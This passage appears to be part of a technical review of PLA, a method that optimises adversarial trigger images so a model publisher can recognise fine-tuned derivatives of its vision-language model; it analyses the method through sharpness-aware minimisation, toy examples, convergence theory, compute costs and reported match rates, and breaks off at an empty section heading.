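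*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) applies the same reasoning to training ordinary networks, to improve their performance on data they have not trained on. Its method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss. In every training step, SAM computes the slope of the loss, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill, and computes the slope again there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them using the second slope. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, this reduced the error rate of one standard network from 18.8% to 16.5%.

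SAM and PLA both look for something that tolerates a change in the weights. SAM looks for weights that will work on unknown test data, while PLA looks for a picture that will work on an unknown derivative model. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes a method that, like PLA, changes both pictures and weights. It trains classifiers to resist adversarial images by altering the pictures and the weights during training so that both changes raise the loss. In PLA, the two changes have opposite effects on the loss, and the final product is the picture rather than a more robust network.

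Foret and colleagues usually set $\rho$ to 0.05, measured over all the weights together. If PLA clips by norm, its weights could move only a hundredth of that distance in total, in a far larger network. This is another reason to doubt that it does, although a good radius for an image classifier may not be good for LLaVA.

The comparison with SAM also helps explain how PLA differs from random noise. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) distinguishes three measures of how fast the loss rises around a point: in the worst direction, along the slope, and on average over all directions. RNA deals with the average, which can stay low even if the loss rises steeply in the few directions that fine-tuning might take. PLA follows the slope, which is the worst direction for small changes. The worst case is never better than the average, so an image that withstands the worst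 case should also withstand random changes of equal length.

### What the small-change argument leaves out

Even for SAM, the straight-line approximation is a weak explanation and may not be the whole reason the method works in practice. *1st-Order Magic* (2024) notes that the loss around the current weights is often far from straight, and that better approximations surprisingly do not lead to better results. Foret and colleagues had already found that performance got worse when they put back the second-order terms that their method drops.

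Trigger images have an additional difficulty, which comes from the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Take the simple case from the last section, in which the target token has only one serious rival. If $m$ is the target's lead in score and $p$ is its probability, then

$$\nabla_\Theta\mathcal{L} = -(1-p)\,\nabla_\Theta m$$

A picture can therefore look insensitive to the weights simply because the model is very confident about it.

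In a made-up example, picture A has a large lead that shrinks quickly as the weights change, and picture B has a smaller lead that shrinks slowly. The weights move a distance of 0.5 in the most harmful direction, and each lead falls linearly with distance.

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead on the original model | 9 | 5 |
| Fall in the lead per unit of weight change | 20 | 4 |
| Loss on the original model | 0.0001 | 0.007 |
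| Loss after the change, by the straight-line formula | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Lead after the change | −1 | 3 |
| True loss after the change | 1.3 | 0.05 |

The ordinary attack ranks A above B, and so does the straight-line formula, despite its penalty for sensitivity. But after the weights change, A no longer produces the target token, while B still gives it a probability of 95%. To find B, a search has to compute the loss at weights that have actually moved. SAM does this by using the slope only to choose a direction, then moving the weights the full distance $\rho$. PLA also moves the weights, but in many small steps.

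### Resistance that builds up

SAM works out its uphill move afresh in every training step. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) describes the usual practice as one or a few uphill steps from the current weights. PLA never goes back to the original weights while it works on a picture, so after $K$ rounds the copy has the weights

$$\Theta_K = \Theta + \beta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathrm{clip}\left(\nabla_{\Theta}\mathcal{L}(x_k;\Theta_k)\right)$$

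where $x_k$ and $\Theta_k$ are the picture and the weights at round $k$, and both updates share one loss.

Each term in this sum is a response to the picture as it was in that round. If the copy learns in round 100 to discount some pattern in the pixels, much of that change is still there in round 900. Restoring the old pattern is then not enough, and the picture may have to produce the target answer in some additional way. SAM does not accumulate its weight changes like this. This accumulation may be a large part of why PLA works, and the small-change argument does not describe it. A researcher could test this without new derivatives by resetting the weights every ten rounds, taking a larger step in each round to make up for the lost distance, and checking whether the triggers survive fine-tuning equally well.

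The resistance also adjusts its own strength, at least as long as clipping does not interfere. In the two-token case, one update moves the weights a distance of

$$\beta\,(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla_\Theta m\rVert$$

At the start, the photograph is unrelated to the target answer, so $p$ is close to zero and the weights move at full speed. Once $p$ reaches 99%, they move at a hundredth of that speed. If an update then pushes the target answer back below its rival, the weights speed up again and the photograph has to be adjusted to raise $p$ again. This back-and-forth could explain why the loss under PLA fluctuates instead of falling smoothly in Wang and colleagues' curves.

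It also means that the resistance has most of its effect early. If PLA started from a finished ordinary trigger, with a very large lead, the weights would hardly move at first and the trigger would hardly change. The trigger and the copy therefore have to be optimised together from the start. The model learning rate then determines whether the trigger gets ahead too easily or never gets ahead, and the right value has to be found by experiment.

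Clipping the gradient by norm would change this behaviour. It scales every long gradient down to the same length, so the weights would move at a constant speed until the gradient became very small. PLA is therefore self-adjusting only if it clips by value or if clipping rarely takes effect.

This also means that PLA finishes the picture on weights that nobody will ever use. By round 1,000, it has long been optimising the picture on a copy that resists the target answer, and no part of the loop checks the picture on the original model. Removing the resistance should normally make the target answer easier to produce, but the picture may have adapted to some peculiarity of the altered copy. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a related difficulty with networks that process graphs, where existing weight-perturbation methods failed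 because the slopes became too small to learn from. Its solution adds the loss on the altered weights to the ordinary loss. PLA does not combine the two losses, but the publisher can easily test each finished picture on the original model and drop those that fail.

### Does the resistance resemble fine-tuning?

Xia and colleagues say that the altered copy simulates the way in which fine-tuning changes a model. For a user's fine-tuning, though, the weights follow a different loss. Write $\ell_j$ for the loss on the batch of training examples in step $j$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. In the simplest form of training, the total change in the weights and its first-order effect on the trigger are

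$$\Delta = -\eta\sum_j\nabla_\Theta\ell_j, \qquad \nabla_\Theta\mathcal{L}\cdot\Delta = -\eta\sum_j\nabla_\Theta\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla_\Theta\ell_j$$

Each product on the right can be positive or negative. Learning a training example may weaken the trigger by making the target answer less probable, strengthen it, or have no effect. PLA replaces the user's loss with the trigger's own loss with the sign reversed, so every small unclipped step makes the target answer less probable. A real user does not have the trigger image and has no reason to train against it, so the direction of the change in PLA's copy is a pessimistic approximation of what happens in a real fine-tuned model.

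PLA is less pessimistic about how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on V7W for 21,000 steps, going through 28,000 examples three times in batches of four. The learning rate peaked at 0.00005 and then fell along a curve, averaging about half the peak. They used AdamW, which rescales the slopes so that a weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step. These details allow a rough estimate of the distance. A weight that moved in the same direction at every step could travel about 0.5. If the steps were unrelated to one another, most of the movement would cancel out, and a typical weight would end up about 0.004 from where it began. Even the lower figure is eight times the most that any weight can move in PLA under clipping by value.

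So PLA tries out a short move in a very harmful direction, and real fine-tuning makes a longer move in a less harmful one. To first order, the two do equal damage if

$$\text{distance in PLA} = \text{distance in fine-tuning}\times\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the fine-tuning change and the most harmful direction. A change of 0.004 in each of seven billion weights has a total length of about 335. If PLA's copy moves a total distance of 1, as it would with slopes of length 10 that kept pointing the same way, the cosine would have to be about 0.003 for the damage to match. That is nearly perpendicular, but still more than 200 times the typical value for a random direction. A brief, targeted resistance can therefore represent a great deal of ordinary training, provided that the training has at least this slight tendency to work against the trigger.

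Some tendency of that kind is likely, because training on sensible answers makes irrelevant ones less probable. How a model comes to prefer another answer may differ, however. Under cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the score $z_i$ of a token is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - 1 \ \text{ for the target token}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = p_i \ \text{ for every other token}$$

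An uphill step in PLA pushes the target's score down and pushes each rival up in proportion to its current probability, so it strengthens the answers the original model was already most likely to give about the picture. Fine-tuning can introduce new rivals. In Xia and colleagues' examples from MathV360K, a set of mathematical questions about pictures, the answers follow the pattern "The answer is 6." A derivative trained on enough of these may begin almost every answer with "The answer is", whatever the picture shows. Fine-tuning on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, trains the model to reply with a word or two. Nothing in PLA specifically trains its copy of the model to answer in either way, so PLA does not optimise the picture to overcome these habits.

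The resistance should at least be in the same part of the model that fine-tuning changes. In Xia and colleagues' successor to PLA, triggers did much worse on derivatives of LLaVA-1.5 when only the vision encoder could resist during optimisation than when only the language model could.

### If derivatives change in other directions

Zhao and colleagues tested PLA's triggers after moving the model's weights in directions unrelated to the trigger, by adding random noise with a typical size of 0.002. On LLaVA-1.5, 68% of the triggers worked with noise in the attention layers, 34% with noise in the feed-forward layers (which hold about twice as many weights), and 13% with noise in both. On Qwen2.5-VL, the corresponding rates were 91%, 79% and 68%.

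By the first-order formula, the noise should have been almost harmless. It predicts that random changes of 0.002 per weight shift the target token's lead by about 0.002 times the length of the lead's slope. With a length of 10, the shift would be 0.02, and even a length of 100 would give only 0.2. Yet on LLaVA-1.5 most of the triggers failed. Either the slope is much steeper than that, or changes of this size are well outside the region in which the loss behaves like a straight line. The second explanation seems more likely to me than a slope in the thousands, but

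 the noise may also have damaged the model in more general ways. Zhao and colleagues' own triggers, which work on a different principle, fell to 48% with noise in the feed-forward layers and 37% with noise in both.

Since 0.002 is smaller than the rough estimate of 0.004 for real fine-tuning, the small-change argument probably does not cover real fine-tuned models either. An image can keep working on PLA's copy of the model through all of that copy's updates and still fail on a model whose parameters have changed more and in a different direction.

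PLA's lead over RNA is evidence that the direction in which it moves the weights is useful. If derivatives drifted in ways unrelated to the trigger, a resisting copy should have little advantage over a noisy one. But the two attacks also differ in how far they move the weights and in whether the changes accumulate, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of direction. A researcher with both sets of weights could compare the directions themselves by computing the angle between the change from fine-tuning and the change PLA made for a given picture.

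If the two turned out to be nearly unrelated, it would make more sense to train the copy on ordinary pictures, questions and answers inside the loop, either instead of training it to resist the picture or as well as doing so. The copy would then pick up habits such as "The answer is", and the picture would have to produce the target answer despite them. However, the publisher would again have to guess at the user's data.

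## What does the simulated resistance cost in trigger strength and convergence?

Resistance makes a trigger harder to find, because the picture has to overcome it within the same perturbation budget. The publisher may give up some of the trigger's strength on the original model for a better chance of it working on derivatives. If the resistance is too strong, the search finds no trigger. An example with two pixels and two weights illustrates both effects, though a real vision-language model is far more complicated.

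### An illustration with two pixels

Suppose that a model computes one score from a picture $x = (x_1, x_2)$, using the weights $w = (2, 0.1)$:

$$w\cdot x = 2x_1 + 0.1x_2$$

A higher score means the target answer is more likely. Each pixel can take any value from −1 to 1, so the strongest trigger is (1, 1), which scores 2.10.

Now let an opponent change the weights by any amount up to a total distance $\rho$. The most harmful change points directly against the picture and lowers the score by $\rho$ times the picture's length, which makes the worst possible score

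$$w\cdot x - \rho\lVert x\rVert$$

The second pixel adds at most 0.1 to the score, but at full strength it increases the picture's length from 1 to 1.41, so the opponent's change does more damage. Reducing that pixel to 0.1 gives up very little of the score and removes most of the extra length.

| Distance $\rho$ the weights can move | Worst score of (1, 1) | Worst score of (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
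| 0 | 2.10 | 2.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.005 |
| 2.1 | −0.87 | −0.10 |

With $\rho = 0.1$, the strongest trigger is still the better choice, so a search against such weak resistance would return the same picture as the ordinary attack. With $\rho = 1$, the second picture is better. Its score on the original weights is 4% lower, but its worst score is 46% higher. With $\rho = 2.1$, the opponent can move the weights further than their own length, which is about 2.0. It can therefore make the score of any picture except a blank one negative, so no trigger works.

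*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2024) makes a similar trade-off for image classifiers. It adjusts the attacker's own model during the attack, using only the adversarial images as data, to find images on a flat part of the loss, where small changes have little effect.

### Too little and too much resistance

In PLA, the model learning rate sets the strength of the resistance, rather than a fixed limit $\rho$. Wang and colleagues varied this rate using the trigger question "Detecting copyright." At low rates, the pictures converged easily but worked poorly on derivatives. At high rates, the resistance kept the pictures from converging, and they lost their effect. The match rate was highest at intermediate rates. Xia and colleagues found the same pattern with their successor to PLA on three derivatives of LLaVA-1.5, trained on everyday photographs (V7W),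 writing in photographs (ST-VQA) and paintings (PaintingForm).

At the lower end of the range, a rate of zero, PLA is the same as the ordinary attack. On a derivative fine-tuned on ChEBI-20, a set of molecule diagrams with descriptions, the ordinary attack had a match rate of 3%, compared with 58% for PLA at its chosen rate.

If the rate is too high, many finished pictures will probably fail on the original model too, which the publisher can see at once. If the rate is too low, the pictures work on the original model, and the publisher sees no problem until they fail on a derivative. A publisher who judges triggers only by how well they work on the original model will therefore tend to choose too little resistance.

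The effect of the rate also depends on the clipping threshold. Xia and colleagues use a rate of 0.0005, five times Wang and colleagues' rate, and a threshold of 0.0005, a tenth of Wang and colleagues' threshold. If both methods clip by value, a weight with a slope of 0.0001 moves five times as far per round in the newer method, while a weight with a slope of 0.005 moves half as far. The newer settings therefore put more of the resistance into the many weights with small slopes. Combining the newer rate with the older threshold would give every weight five times the resistance it has in the original PLA.

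Zhao and colleagues found a much milder trade-off when they simulated resistance differently. Their method keeps the weights fixed and disturbs the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. With disturbances of total length 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, the match rates on a derivative trained on MathV360K were 45%, 49% and 49%, against 42% with no disturbance. On a derivative trained to write code for diagrams, they were 31%, 37% and 34%, against 28%. The middle setting was best or equal best on all four derivatives tested, but the rate on each varied by no more than 6 points across this tenfold range of strengths.

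This method starts a new disturbance in every round, so resistance cannot build up as it does in PLA. Its triggers also survive fairly well without any disturbance, so there is less to gain from choosing the right amount. The method may also have an upper limit at some disturbance strength above 1.0.

### What a higher loss means

In Wang and colleagues' curves, PLA's loss fluctuates and stays higher than the losses of the ordinary attack and the random noise attack as the rounds go on.

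However, the attacks calculate their losses on different weights. If the curves show these losses, part of PLA's higher loss comes from the copy's resistance, and the same picture may have a much lower loss on the original model. To measure how much the simulated resistance weakens the trigger, a researcher would have to run every finished picture on the original weights.

A higher loss also need not mean fewer matches. If the loss for the whole target answer is $\mathcal{L}$, the model's probability of writing exactly that answer is

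$$p = e^{-\mathcal{L}}$$

When the loss is below 0.69, the target answer has a probability above 50%. Each token in the answer must then have a probability above 50%, which makes it the model's first choice. A model that always picks the most likely token will write the target answer whether the loss is 0.5 or 0.001. The ordinary attack uses many of its rounds to lower the loss further below this point, which widens the target answer's lead on the original model but may not help the trigger work on derivatives.

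Rounding the weights to 8 bits gives a rough test of trigger strength near the original model. Zhao and colleagues found that 79% of PLA's triggers worked on LLaVA-1.5 after rounding, compared with 64% of ordinary triggers. On Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 94% and 81%. Rounding does change the model slightly, but if PLA's triggers were much weaker on the original weights, they should have done worse than ordinary triggers in this test.

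Random noise is a clearer case of weakening triggers without making them more resistant. On the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL, RNA's triggers worked 69% of the time, 12 percentage points less than ordinary ones. When Xia and colleagues compared the two attacks on ten derivatives of a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, RNA did worse on seven and equally well on three. Either of the weaknesses described earlier, a badly chosen noise level or unhelpful directions, could explain this.

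### More rounds and larger changes

Wang and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the perturbation budget on the ChEBI-20 derivative, again with "Detecting copyright." The first table shows how the match rate changed with the number of rounds.

| Rounds | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 32% | 35% | 43% | 48% | 56% | 58% | 53% |

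A pixel value can reach its maximum allowed change in 16 rounds, yet none of the triggers worked on the derivative after 200 rounds. Of the 58-point improvement, 23 points came late, between rounds 600 and 1,000. In Zhao and colleagues' method, which has no accumulating resistance, the match rate rose quickly until about round 600 and slowly after that. The comparison is loose because the two methods have different targets and were tested on different models.

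The second table shows the effect of the perturbation budget, in 255ths of the brightness range.

| Budget | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 58% | 63% | 52% | 59% |

Budgets of 4 or less produced no matches. The test measured only the derivative model, so these small changes may have been too weak even for the original model, or they may have worked there but not survived fine-tuning. Running the same pictures on the original model would distinguish the two.

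A budget of 128 gained only one point over a budget of 16, although it lets each pixel value move by half the full range, which would visibly spoil the photograph. Xia and colleagues saw little improvement above 16 on their three derivatives, and their match rate levelled off or fell after about 1,000 rounds.

The small declines in both tables may be due to chance. One question-answer pair with 200 photographs gives 200 triggers, so the fall from 58% to 53% after round 1,000 is a net loss of about ten triggers, and each rate has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. The results for large budgets also fall and then rise, which looks more like noise around a plateau than a real decline. But a plateau still needs an explanation, since a larger budget allows every picture that a smaller one does and many more.

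### Why the search does not settle

The two-pixel example gives one possible explanation if the opponent works gradually, as PLA's copy does. The picture starts blank. In each round, each pixel moves by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score, staying between −1 and 1, while each weight decreases by the model learning rate multiplied by its pixel. The result after 1,000 rounds depends on the rate.

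| Model learning rate | First pixel | Second pixel | Score on the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | Swings between −1 and 1 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| 0.003 | Swings between −1 and 1 | Swings between −1 and 1 | −2.1 to 2.1 |

At the lowest rate, both weights stay positive and the image matches the ordinary trigger. At the middle rate, the smaller weight falls to zero after about 100 rounds. The second pixel then reverses, because raising it no longer helps. Once the pixel becomes negative, the weight starts to rise, which eventually makes the pixel reverse again, and this cycle repeats for as long as the loop runs. The larger weight is still about half its original size at round 1,000, so the search keeps the first pixel, to which the model responds strongly, at 1 throughout and stops relying on the second.

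At the highest rate, the larger weight also reaches zero, after about 670 rounds, and the first pixel starts to swing too. The finished picture could then have almost any score on the original weights, depending on the round in which the loop stops.

The total fall in a weight depends on the product of the learning rate, the number of rounds and the size of the pixel, so doubling any one of them doubles the resistance. In this example, a larger budget therefore strengthens both the picture and the resistance, and more rounds bring the search closer to the point where the first pixel starts to swing. A similar effect may explain the plateaus in LLaVA, although its response to the pixels is more complex.

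It also means that Wang and colleagues' test of the number of rounds mixed two effects. Running 500 rounds instead of 1,000 halves both the time the picture has to improve and the time the copy has to resist. A publisher who runs fewer rounds to save computing time should probably raise the model learning rate to compensate. A researcher could separate the effects by comparing 500 rounds at double the rate with 1,000 rounds at the usual rate.

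In the two-pixel example, the search can converge only to a blank picture with both weights at zero, which is useless as a trigger. It produces a good trigger only if it stops after the weaker weight reaches zero and before the stronger one does. PLA has the same problem in principle, because its weights have no fixed limit either.

### What optimisation theory can promise

Convergence is better understood for the ordinary attack, because its search only involves minimisation. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020) explains that, under mild assumptions, projected gradient descent provably reaches a stationary point, where the slope gives no direction for further improvement. The survey notes that general min-max problems have no widely accepted tool of this kind. However, the standard proofs do not cover the fixed-size sign steps that both PLA and the ordinary attack use.

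The simplest method for min-max problems, gradient descent-ascent, steps downhill in one set of variables and uphill in the other, as PLA does. Researchers understand these problems best when the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped) in the first set and concave (roughly dome-shaped) in the second. The loss of a vision-language model is neither convex in the picture nor concave in the weights.

Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *STay-ON-the-Ridge*, show that descent-ascent can fail to reach the solution even with only two variables. In one example, it ended in the same endless cycle from every starting point except the solution itself. In another, it moved to the edge of the allowed region unless it started close to the solution. They also note that no known method based on gradient descent was guaranteed to reach even a local equilibrium, where neither side can gain much from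 a small move.

A full equilibrium, where neither side can gain from any move, may not exist. One example is the loss $(\theta - \omega)^2$, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The minimising side can gain by matching the other number unless the two are already equal, in which case the maximising side can gain by moving away.

Daskalakis and colleagues also present a method that does converge to a local equilibrium, but it needs information about the curvature of the loss and works through the variables one at a time, which would mean about seven billion stages for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

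The relative size of the two steps also matters. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019) report in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* that descent-ascent with equal step sizes can cycle or diverge. They prove that it finds a stationary point efficiently with two different step sizes, provided that the loss is concave in the variables being maximised. This result doesn't cover PLA, but it is a good reason to consider the picture's step size and the model's learning rate together. Both papers on trigger images varied only the learning rate. A publisher could record how much each update changes the loss to see directly whether the picture's updates or the copy's have the larger effect.

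More recently, *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that uses only slopes and provably reaches a point where the slopes for both sides are close to zero, provided the loss meets certain conditions. The main condition is met if, for example, the loss curves up or down in every direction of the maximised variables wherever the slope in those variables is zero.

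LLaVA's weights do not have this property. Doubling one matrix in an attention layer and halving the next one can leave every answer unchanged, so the loss is completely flat in some directions. The model might still meet the main condition in another way, but the proof would be of limited use to a publisher, because a point where both slopes are zero could be like the blank picture in the example, with no usable trigger.

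Because the search doesn't converge, the publisher can't easily tell when a picture is finished. A low loss on the copy may last only a few rounds. The publisher could save a picture every 20 rounds or so near the end, test them all on the original model and a few slightly altered copies, and keep the one that works on the most models. These tests would take little time compared with the search.

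### Memory and computing time

PLA has to store the changing weights, their gradients, and a copy of the original weights to restore before the next image. The approximate memory totals for seven billion weights, excluding activations, are as follows.

| | 16 bits per number | 32 bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the changing copy | 14 GB | 28 GB |
| Slopes | 14 GB | 28 GB |
| Untouched weights | 14 GB | 28 GB |
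| Total | 42 GB | 84 GB |

The ordinary attack would need only the memory listed in the first row. An H100 processor usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the 32-bit version of PLA would slightly exceed that if the publisher kept everything on the processor, even without counting temporary results.

The untouched weights can stay in the computer's main memory instead of on the processor, though, because the loop uses them once per picture and copying them back should take a few seconds at most. A publisher who clips by value can also free most of the memory that the slopes take up. Each weight's step then depends only on its own slope, so the program can update one layer at a time during the backward calculation and discard that layer's slopes immediately. This would not work with clipping by norm, which requires the length of the whole list of slopes before any weight can move.

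Saving time is harder. Zhao and colleagues report that their method takes about 6 minutes per trigger on one H100. Each round runs the model forwards and backwards twice, which takes about twice as much computation as the ordinary attack. The earlier estimate for PLA was 1.5 to 2.5 times as much, so PLA should take roughly as long. At 6 minutes each, a full set of 1,000 triggers would take 100 hours on one H100.

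The ordinary attack can also process many pictures together on one processor, because they all use the same fixed weights. PLA needs a separate copy of the weights for each picture, and that copy changes during the search. If several pictures shared a copy, it would learn to resist all of them at once, which would be a different method with a different best learning rate. A publisher with several processors can still make triggers in parallel, since the searches are independent.

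Fine-tuning the eighteen derivatives considered earlier would also take about a hundred hours, so for a full set of triggers, PLA saves little computing time over optimising against real derivatives. A publisher who needs only 100 triggers could make them in about 10 hours.

### Choosing the rate without the derivative

Wang and colleagues, and later Xia and colleagues, studied the model learning rate by measuring match rates on models they had fine-tuned themselves. Xia and colleagues also tested the learning rate on three of the derivatives that appear in their main results. A publisher has no match rates for the model it will eventually want to test.

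This probably makes the reported match rates too favourable, but the effect should be small because choosing one number from a short list leaves little room to fit particular models. Wang and colleagues also used one set of defaults for derivatives trained on very different tasks, from paintings to molecules, and PLA did far better than the ordinary attack on all of them. The best rate therefore doesn't seem to depend closely on the subject of the training data. However, these derivatives all had similar, fairly light training, so the experiments do not show whether the same rate would suit a model trained for much longer.

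The publisher could choose the rate by fine-tuning two or three test models of its own, which would take several hours each. It would have to guess at the user's data again, but a poor guess would matter less than if it optimised every picture against those models.

A publisher can also make triggers at several rates. Suppose that the right rate gives a 60% match rate on a derivative and a wrong one gives 5%. A publisher who makes all its triggers at one rate gets 60% or 5%, depending on the guess. If it divides them equally among three rates and only one is right, it gets about 23%. That is less than half of the best result, but far above the match rate for unrelated models, which is zero or close to it.

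## How often do the triggers survive real fine-tuning?

In Wang and colleagues' test, a little over half of PLA's triggers still worked after fine-tuning, while almost none of the ordinary attack's did. Two later groups reran both attacks on derivatives of the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and PLA did worse both times, with match rates of 18% to 55% in one rerun and 0% to 49% in the other.

### The original test

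Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on each of six datasets, once with LoRA and once in full, for three passes each time. They then tested each attack's 1,000 triggers on the twelve resulting models.

| Dataset | Pictures | Answers the derivative learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| V7W | Everyday photographs | A few words, such as "Double decker bus." |
| ST-VQA | Photographs with writing in them | A word or a name |
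| TextVQA | Photographs with writing in them | A word, a name or a number |
| PaintingForm | Paintings | A long paragraph of analysis |
| MathV360K | Charts, geometry problems and puzzles | "The answer is" and a number, word or letter |
| ChEBI-20 | Diagrams of molecules | A description of the molecule |

The next table gives the average match rates. Instructional Fingerprinting is the rival method that trains secret answers into the model before release.

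| Method | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PLA | 55% | 52% |
| Random noise attack | 22% | 16% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 21% | 11% |
| Ordinary attack | 3% | 2% |

PLA scored only 3 points lower after full fine-tuning than after LoRA, while Instructional Fingerprinting lost almost half of its matches. LoRA trains far fewer parameters, but it is not milder in every respect, since Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for LoRA, four times their rate for full fine-tuning.

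PLA's lead over the ordinary attack does not depend on ChEBI-20, the dataset of molecule diagrams, whose images look least like ordinary photographs. Under LoRA, the lead averaged 52 points with ChEBI-20 and about 51 points without it.

The choice of question and answer mattered much more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Under LoRA, PLA's match rate was 72% for "Please stop." and 40% for "Describe the image." Each figure comes from 1,200 queries (200 photographs on each of six derivatives), so the 32-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

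Xia and colleagues later measured the same five pairs separately, using triggers from their own method on three derivatives of LLaVA-1.5. "Describe the image." again did worst on average, at 49%, while the others averaged 61% to 74%. But "Please stop." fell from first place to fourth, and did worst of all on the ST-VQA derivative. So the everyday question seems to be fairly consistently weak, but no particular odd question seems dependably strong. A publisher can guard against a poor choice by spreading its triggers over several pairs.

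### A second test on LLaVA-1.5

Xia and colleagues used the same five pairs, another 200 ImageNet photographs and five of the six datasets. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA, using Wang and colleagues' learning rate and batch size. The table lists the datasets from smallest to largest.

| Dataset | Training examples | Ordinary attack | Random noise attack | PLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaintingForm | 20,000 | 21% | 20% | 55% |
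| ST-VQA | 26,000 | 28% | 31% | 43% |
| V7W | 28,000 | 31% | 28% | 51% |
| TextVQA | 35,000 | 11% | 14% | 21% |
| MathV360K | 50,000 | 11% | 9% | 18% |
| Average | | 20% | 20% | 38% |

PLA's average lead over the ordinary attack shrank from about 51 points to about 17. Roughly half of the change came from PLA doing worse and half from the ordinary attack doing better.

The ordinary attack's results are more surprising. In the original test, it averaged 3% over six LoRA derivatives, so it could have reached at most about 21% on any one of them, even if it had failed completely on the other five. In the re-run, it reached 31% on V7W and 28% on ST-VQA. With 1,000 queries per derivative, the sampling error is about 1.5 points, far too small to explain the difference.

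The derivatives did learn from fine-tuning, so a failure to learn does not explain why the ordinary triggers survived. Xia and colleagues tested each derivative on 5,000 questions from its own field. Accuracy rose from 22% to 65% on ST-VQA, from 16% to 51% on TextVQA, from 27% to 58% on MathV360K and from 0.6% to 38% on V7W. The low starting score on V7W probably reflects the form of the answers, since the original LLaVA can recognise a bus but may not describe it in the expected words. Much of what the V7W derivative learned may therefore have been how to phrase a short answer, which would leave more of the original model's behaviour in place.

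Random noise brought no average gain in this test, although it had raised the match rate from 3% to 22% in the original test.

The re-run's figures for Instructional Fingerprinting and PLA do not support a ranking of the two. Xia and colleagues measured PLA themselves but took the Instructional Fingerprinting figures from Wang and colleagues' paper, and the two papers report very different results for the other attacks. Instructional Fingerprinting has the higher figure on two datasets, 30% to 21% on TextVQA and 24% to 18% on MathV360K.

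### Other original models

Xia and colleagues repeated the comparison on two families of open models, InternVL3.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL. In addition to the five earlier datasets, they fine-tuned the smaller versions on five specialist ones, which cover pathology, driving, financial charts, satellite images and science. Zhao and colleagues tested the attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives averages over each group of derivatives.

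| Original model | Fine-tuning | Derivatives | Ordinary attack | Random noise attack | PLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | LoRA | 5 | 39% | 35% | 57% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Full | 5 | 33% | 29% | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | LoRA, specialist data | 5 | 53% | 45% | 73% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | LoRA | 5 | 26% | 25% | 39% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Full | 5 | 31% | 30% | 45% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | LoRA, specialist data | 5 | 33% | 26% | 55% |
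| InternVL3.5-8B | Not specified | 5 | 15% | 17% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Full | 6 | 19% | 31% | 41% |

PLA's lead is smaller than in the original test, but PLA beat both other attacks on all 40 models Xia and colleagues tested, including the LLaVA derivatives. Its lead over the ordinary attack ranged from 7 to 34 points.

In Xia and colleagues' tests, ordinary triggers did worst on the larger models, averaging 20% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 15% on InternVL3.5-8B, compared with 26% to 53% across the groups of two-billion-weight derivatives. PLA's rates do not follow this pattern, and its largest average lead, 30 points, was on InternVL3.5-8B. If ordinary triggers become more fragile as models grow, simulated resistance would matter more for larger models, which publishers most want to protect. Three model families are too few to establish this, and they differ in much more than size.

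The match rate is hard to predict from the subject of the training data. PaintingForm derivatives gave PLA its highest rates on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, but its lowest on all three groups of InternVL3.5 derivatives trained on the standard datasets. Results on the specialist datasets were more consistent across models, with science questions giving the highest rate on both (86% and 73%) and pathology questions the lowest (55% and 40%). Xia and colleagues used 30,000 examples from each specialist dataset except the pathology one. PLA's rates on InternVL3.5-2B still ranged from 46% for driving to 73% for science across those equal-sized datasets, so the content of the examples must matter as well as their number.

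The amount a derivative learns may also matter more than whether its maker used LoRA. On Qwen2-VL-2B, full fine-tuning and LoRA produced almost the same test scores for V7W, TextVQA and PaintingForm, and PLA's match rates were within 5 points of each other. For MathV360K, full fine-tuning reached 86% accuracy and LoRA reached 67%, while PLA's match rate was 38% after full fine-tuning and 60% after LoRA. ST-VQA fits this pattern less well, because full fine-tuning reached 89% accuracy against LoRA's 48%, but the match rate was only 8 points lower.

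### Derivatives that other people made

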